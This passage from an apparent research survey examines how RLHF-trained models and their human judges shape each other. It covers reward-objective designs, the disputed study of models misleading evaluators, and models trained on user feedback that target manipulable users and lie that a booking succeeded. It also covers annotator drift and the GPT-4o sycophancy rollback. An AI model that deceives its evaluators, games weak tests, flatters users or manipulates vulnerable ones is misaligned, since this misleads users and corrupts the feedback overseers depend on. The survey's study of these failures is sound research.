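Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several fail on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one.

| Objective | What the learner maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score from the person at that moment | Pays the learner to make the person easier to please |
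| Final reward | The whole history's score from the person at the end | Ignores earlier objections entirely, so it permits even more influence |
| Initial reward | Every step's score from the person at the start | Locks in early views, and still pushes the poet into misery |
| Natural shifts | Scores from the person as they would have developed without the learner | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still pushes the poet |
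| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how the person would have developed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only choice |
| Myopic reward | The next step's score only | Still favours clickbait, and makes the learner less capable |
| Privileged reward | Scores from one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still push the person away from it |
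| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only choice |

The paper likens TAMER to the real-time objective because the trainer scores each action as it happens. It likens standard RLHF for language models to the final-reward objective because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

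In the garden, if we count a clean walk as doing nothing, the two most cautious objectives would lead to two clean walks. That result seems right. But the same numbers could describe a dog that coaxes a tired owner into exercise, which the owner dislikes at first and then enjoys. Carroll and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to argue that we can't tell a welcome change of mind from manipulation using the mathematics alone.

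The examples are tiny, and they assume that the designer knows every reward function and how it changes. This assumption strengthens the argument, because the difficulty remains even with full information. Adding the scores together is a weaker step. The total of 5 in the last column combines a −1 from a strict teacher with a +6 from a charmed one, and philosophers dispute whether scores from a person's different selves share a scale.

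### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had also relied on simple tests.

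They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether an answer or program came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
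| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's headline figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage-point increases taken from the first and last rows. The models' true accuracy barely improved. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that sometimes passed every test an evaluator thought of but failed the full set.

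The experiment shows a learner exploiting its evaluators' limits, but gives no evidence that their standards shifted. The evaluators arrived after training had finished and judged whether answers were correct for both versions. Because the answers had changed, a teacher with a fixed standard could have produced all of these results.

### A failed replication

The claim that ordinary RLHF causes this has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The model in training was given only a short piece of it, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Because the model usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, the model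 could increase its reward only by sounding right. In their rerun of the original set-up, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both model and judge the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the added text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the gain. Even without that text, reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which suggests that the original result was fragile in other ways too.

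*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate supervisors who have no time to check it. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

Both sides may be partly right. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so the evaluators' errors are still a sound measure of how those particular models affected people. The models' arguments were shaped by a judge that didn't have the passage, but they also fooled evaluators who had it and were short of time. However, the reading figures can no longer be used to estimate what a well-built RLHF system does. It is less clear whether the programming figure can. The training software cut off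 roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that effect.

They don't dispute the incentive itself, which they say has already caused trouble in commercial systems trained on user feedback. (OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 for being too flattering.)

### Users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and repeatedly updated it on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

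In mock therapy sessions, the model learned to give users the encouragement they wanted for habits such as drug use. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking.

The smoking example comes closest to Carroll and colleagues' model, because the first reply changes what the user does, the user enjoys it, and later ratings improve. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy and political conversations, users already had their tastes and the model only had to discover them. The booking lie relied on what users couldn't see.

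In the most worrying result, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. This targeting earns a higher average rating. Suppose each user gives +1 to a reply they like and −1 to one they don't. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that gives each group the replies it likes averages 1. A developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the difference, but nothing in the ratings penalises the targeting. Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about them.

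Williams and colleagues' countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy sessions, yet it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of their trips.

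The study involved no real people, so it shows what training can produce if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their rates of harm shouldn't be assumed to hold for current systems, although the arithmetic of targeting doesn't depend on a model's age.

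### People who pick up a machine's bias

A machine can shift people's judgement even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the main one, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on those answers classified 65.3% of the groups as more sad.

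New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the network's answer to each one after giving their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they saw any of the network's answers to 56.3% afterwards, a large effect (d = 0.84, in standard deviations). It reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. People gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

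Three other groups of 50 helped to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the label.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Average rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated the bias in its training labels because the labels were noisy. If labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", a network will match the most labels by always answering "sad", and theirs did. When the labels were accurate but had the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%. Inconsistent teachers may therefore bias a learner more than their own average bias suggests.

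It was also reasonable for people to learn from the network, which was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people who had trained it. In another experiment, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving right. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32). With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

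The researchers also showed people pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted White men. The share of participants' choices that picked a White man as the most likely financial manager rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. That share didn't rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

Despite the paper's title, the feedback loop was incomplete, because the network trained on people's answers influenced new people but was never retrained on their answers. Retraining it on the last group's answers would presumably have started the next round from a larger bias. But people also corrected some of their initial bias when working alone, so the bias needn't have kept growing. The participants weren't trying to teach the network, and the network wasn't rewarded for changing their judgement.

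### Later evidence and warnings

Related studies provide stronger evidence that AI influences people's judgement than that this influence feeds back into AI. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers from their photographs. When people saw advice presented as coming from an AI, stereotyped advice increased gender stereotyping, and advice that went against the stereotypes reversed it. But people chose with the advice in front of them, so the study doesn't replicate the learned bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people matched a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly. It argues that such decisions feed into the data for the next model, but the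 experiments don't establish this.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides better evidence of learned bias. In three experiments, people classified images of fictitious tissue samples, and most participants had help from a biased AI for the first 60 images. Everyone then classified 25 more alone, to test whether the bias persisted without the AI. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced their acquired bias more than telling them it was right 80% of the time, and a general warning about errors and bias also reduced it. But people who had the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked unaided.

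A warning protects the person's judgement but doesn't change the learner's incentive, and people may reward the behaviour that changes them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic answers were common across leading models. These answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but also made them trust and prefer the AI more. If developers train on such preferences, the answers that change people's judgement will also receive higher reward.

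## Evidence from language models trained in repeated rounds of human feedback

Wen and colleagues' evaluators evaluated the model only after its training had finished. But developers often train a model on human comparisons, ask people to compare the new model's answers, and then train again. In each round the model learns from the judges, and the judges see better answers than before, so either could change the other. Published accounts include much more information about the model than about the judges.

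### Rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic described such a loop in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers trained the best model they could, had crowd workers compare that model's answers, and added the results to their existing comparisons. They then fitted new reward models to the combined data, trained new language models against them, and started again. The repeated rounds were meant to make the reward model more reliable for high-scoring answers. Training pushes the language model towards such answers, but the reward model was least reliable there because the early comparisons included few of them.

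To check that fresh comparisons helped by more than just adding data, the researchers trained two models with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set contained only answers from early models. The other was an even mixture of early models' answers, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from models trained in the feedback loop. Crowd workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

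Meta collected human feedback in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected new comparisons with the latest model before each round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. The third version of the model, trained only on answers from the version before it, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

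The 14 batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last seven supplied about 80% of the total. A reward model fitted to all of them therefore mostly reflects late judgements, even without the discounting of old labels that Son and colleagues tested.

### How the judges' reference point can move

Comparing answers became harder as the models improved. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early answers, but on only 67% of comparisons between answers from the repeated rounds of training. At Meta, the share of choices marked "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. *Llama 2* attributes this to annotators having to choose between two equally good answers.

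Judges with a fixed standard would produce the same pattern. In the standard reward model, people prefer the better of two answers 88% of the time if the scores are 2 points apart, as in the garden example, but only 62% if the gap shrinks to half a point. But a judge who has read hundreds of polished answers may also come to expect more, as the dog trainers did, and reserve "significantly better" for larger differences. Meta's figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations, because the annotators changed in other ways too. Meta asked them to write simple prompts at first and harder ones later, hired more of them over time, and found that they worked faster with practice.

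A shift in what the labels mean would affect training. Meta trained its reward models to score two answers further apart when the annotator had marked one as significantly better. If annotators used that label for larger differences in quality in some months than in others, the reward model would be trained as though those differences were the same size.

Comparisons also do not determine the overall level of the scores, because they show only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If judges compared early answers only with each other, and late answers only with each other, adding 10 points to every late answer would fit the data equally well. Comparing answers from different rounds puts their scores on the same scale. Anthropic used models from several rounds at once, which allowed such comparisons, though it did so mainly to keep the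 answers varied.

### What is known about the judges

The closest evidence of judges adapting to a model comes from people who were checking its work rather than training it. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners choose criteria for a model's answers and grade the answers with a thumbs up or down. The model's task was to pick out well-known names from 100 tweets. Five of the practitioners wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to do. For example, two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

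The participants adapted to the model's behaviour, but the model didn't learn from their grades, so the study shows only the human side of co-adaptation. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have led participants to fixed criteria, because the criteria depended on the answers they saw. The study didn't test this, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. One participant twice marked an answer down only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a person's grades can stay consistent even after their opinion changes.

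Human teachers' performance can also change when there is no learner. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, analysed the records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Eighteen workers, or 0.7%, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session, and nine of those had passed the attention checks. If every worker had been steadily 95% accurate, chance would have produced about one drop that large. Less accurate workers are more likely to show a large drop by chance, but most of the 18 declines are probably real. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply, while another lapsed for about 20 and recovered. These records show only change over time. The declines seem to reflect lapses of attention more than a shift in standards,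 because each photograph had a correct label and other workers stayed accurate on the same ones.

Some ratings may not reflect a settled standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two public datasets. In one, a person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and those who rated similar prompts less consistently tended to give lower harm ratings. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

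That figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were more accurate. Someone who rates every prompt near 100 will always look consistent, so the filter may partly select people who favour high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their results show that people give unstable ratings, but don't establish a trend over time, let alone a response to a model in training.

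Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful annotation work gradually makes raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If strain moves many raters in the same direction, hiring more of them doesn't cancel the effect. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, whose chance of preferring the comforting answer is 15 points higher. The overall preference for that answer then rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to its lead in reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of giving that answer by

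exp(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

This is only a hypothesis, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. They propose an audit for drift that remains after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions. Such drift would show that raters had changed over time, but it would count as adaptation to the learner only if the learner's answers had caused the strain.

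### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

More recent accounts from developers give less detail about how the rounds work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes Meta's explanation of how it used comparisons to train reward models for Llama 2, but reports finding nothing related in follow-up work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process in general terms. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each involving new training. The training combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. OpenAI didn't disclose the weight of each signal, who supplied the human judgements or how often it collected new ones.

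In the same account, OpenAI explains what went wrong with one of these updates, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the sycophancy worse, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

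Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and preferences between answers, the same kind of judgement the new reward signal used, so if users' approval was a poor guide, this affected both training and the trial.

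On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began replacing the whole update with an earlier version of GPT-4o. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The episode shows a model adapting to its users' approval, but it isn't evidence that the users' standards changed. They may have rewarded flattery all along. OpenAI's accounts don't include ratings of the same answers made before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can check whether those standards changed.

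### Lock-in between models and their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an AI and its users keep learning from each other. In its mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. People don't realise that the AI's opinion already includes their own, so they count the same evidence again each time it comes back to them.

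Every round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If this product is 0.5, a piece of evidence eventually counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or twice what it should. The group is then overconfident, but new measurements still bring it to the right number. If the product is above 1, the weight of the earliest measurements grows without limit and outweighs everything learned later, so the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 on both sides put the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give the AI less weight as the group grows. The model also leaves out forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking.

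They also simulated the loop with 100 software agents, each run by a small language model. The agents consulted an "authority" that had read all of their opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the mechanism can work among language models, but people may not update their beliefs the same way.

Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a separate website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion, and tested whether the trend in variety turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test.

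The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, this variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures showed less variety after version changes, but only two of the decreases were statistically significant. The decrease in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

The conversations don't show that users and models influenced each other in a feedback loop. OpenAI may never have trained on WildChat's conversations, so the researchers had to assume that these resembled the ones OpenAI did use. People may also bring different tasks to a new model version, and they can write less varied messages without holding less varied beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped, and call for randomised experiments.

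### Re-rating old answers

Ratings of new answers can't show whether the model or its judges changed. If a model's answers average 60 out of 100 in January and 66 in June, the model, the judges or both may have changed.

The fixed recordings suggested earlier for training sessions have a direct equivalent here. The developer keeps a fixed set of January's answers and has the judges rate them again in June, unmarked and mixed in with new ones. The results might be:

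| | January's answers | June's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in January | 60 | Unknown |
| Judged in June | 52 | 66 |

The judges have become 8 points stricter, and by the standard they used in June, the model has improved by 14 points. Nobody can directly measure how the judges would have scored June's answers in January, because those answers didn't exist yet. A reward model fitted in January could estimate that score, but reward models are unreliable on answers better than those they were trained on.

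Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. It could have asked annotators to judge some of them again, but *Llama 2* reports no such repeat judgments.

A changed rating shows that the judges have changed, but the cause could be new instructions, fatigue or staff turnover rather than the model. To isolate the model's effect, a developer could randomly assign judges to two groups that work for the same months under the same instructions. One group would grade the improving model, while the other would grade only answers from January's model. Both would then re-rate the fixed set. Any change common to both groups would come from time or working conditions, and any difference between them, beyond chance, would come from exposure to the improving model. Some of the old answers should appear as pairs, because judges can choose between two answers without a baseline.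 The set also needs to be large enough that judges don't recognise answers and repeat their earlier scores.

The less consistent people's ratings are, the more repeat ratings the test needs. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' datasets, the same person's ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by 23.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 22.2. With that much variation, the test would need roughly 660 repeat ratings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups, or more if one person's ratings tend to shift together. The total of about 1,300 ratings would equal 0.5% of the comparisons in Meta's last weekly batch. Outside researchers can't run even the simpler version of the test on most existing data, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice in the widely used RLHF datasets.
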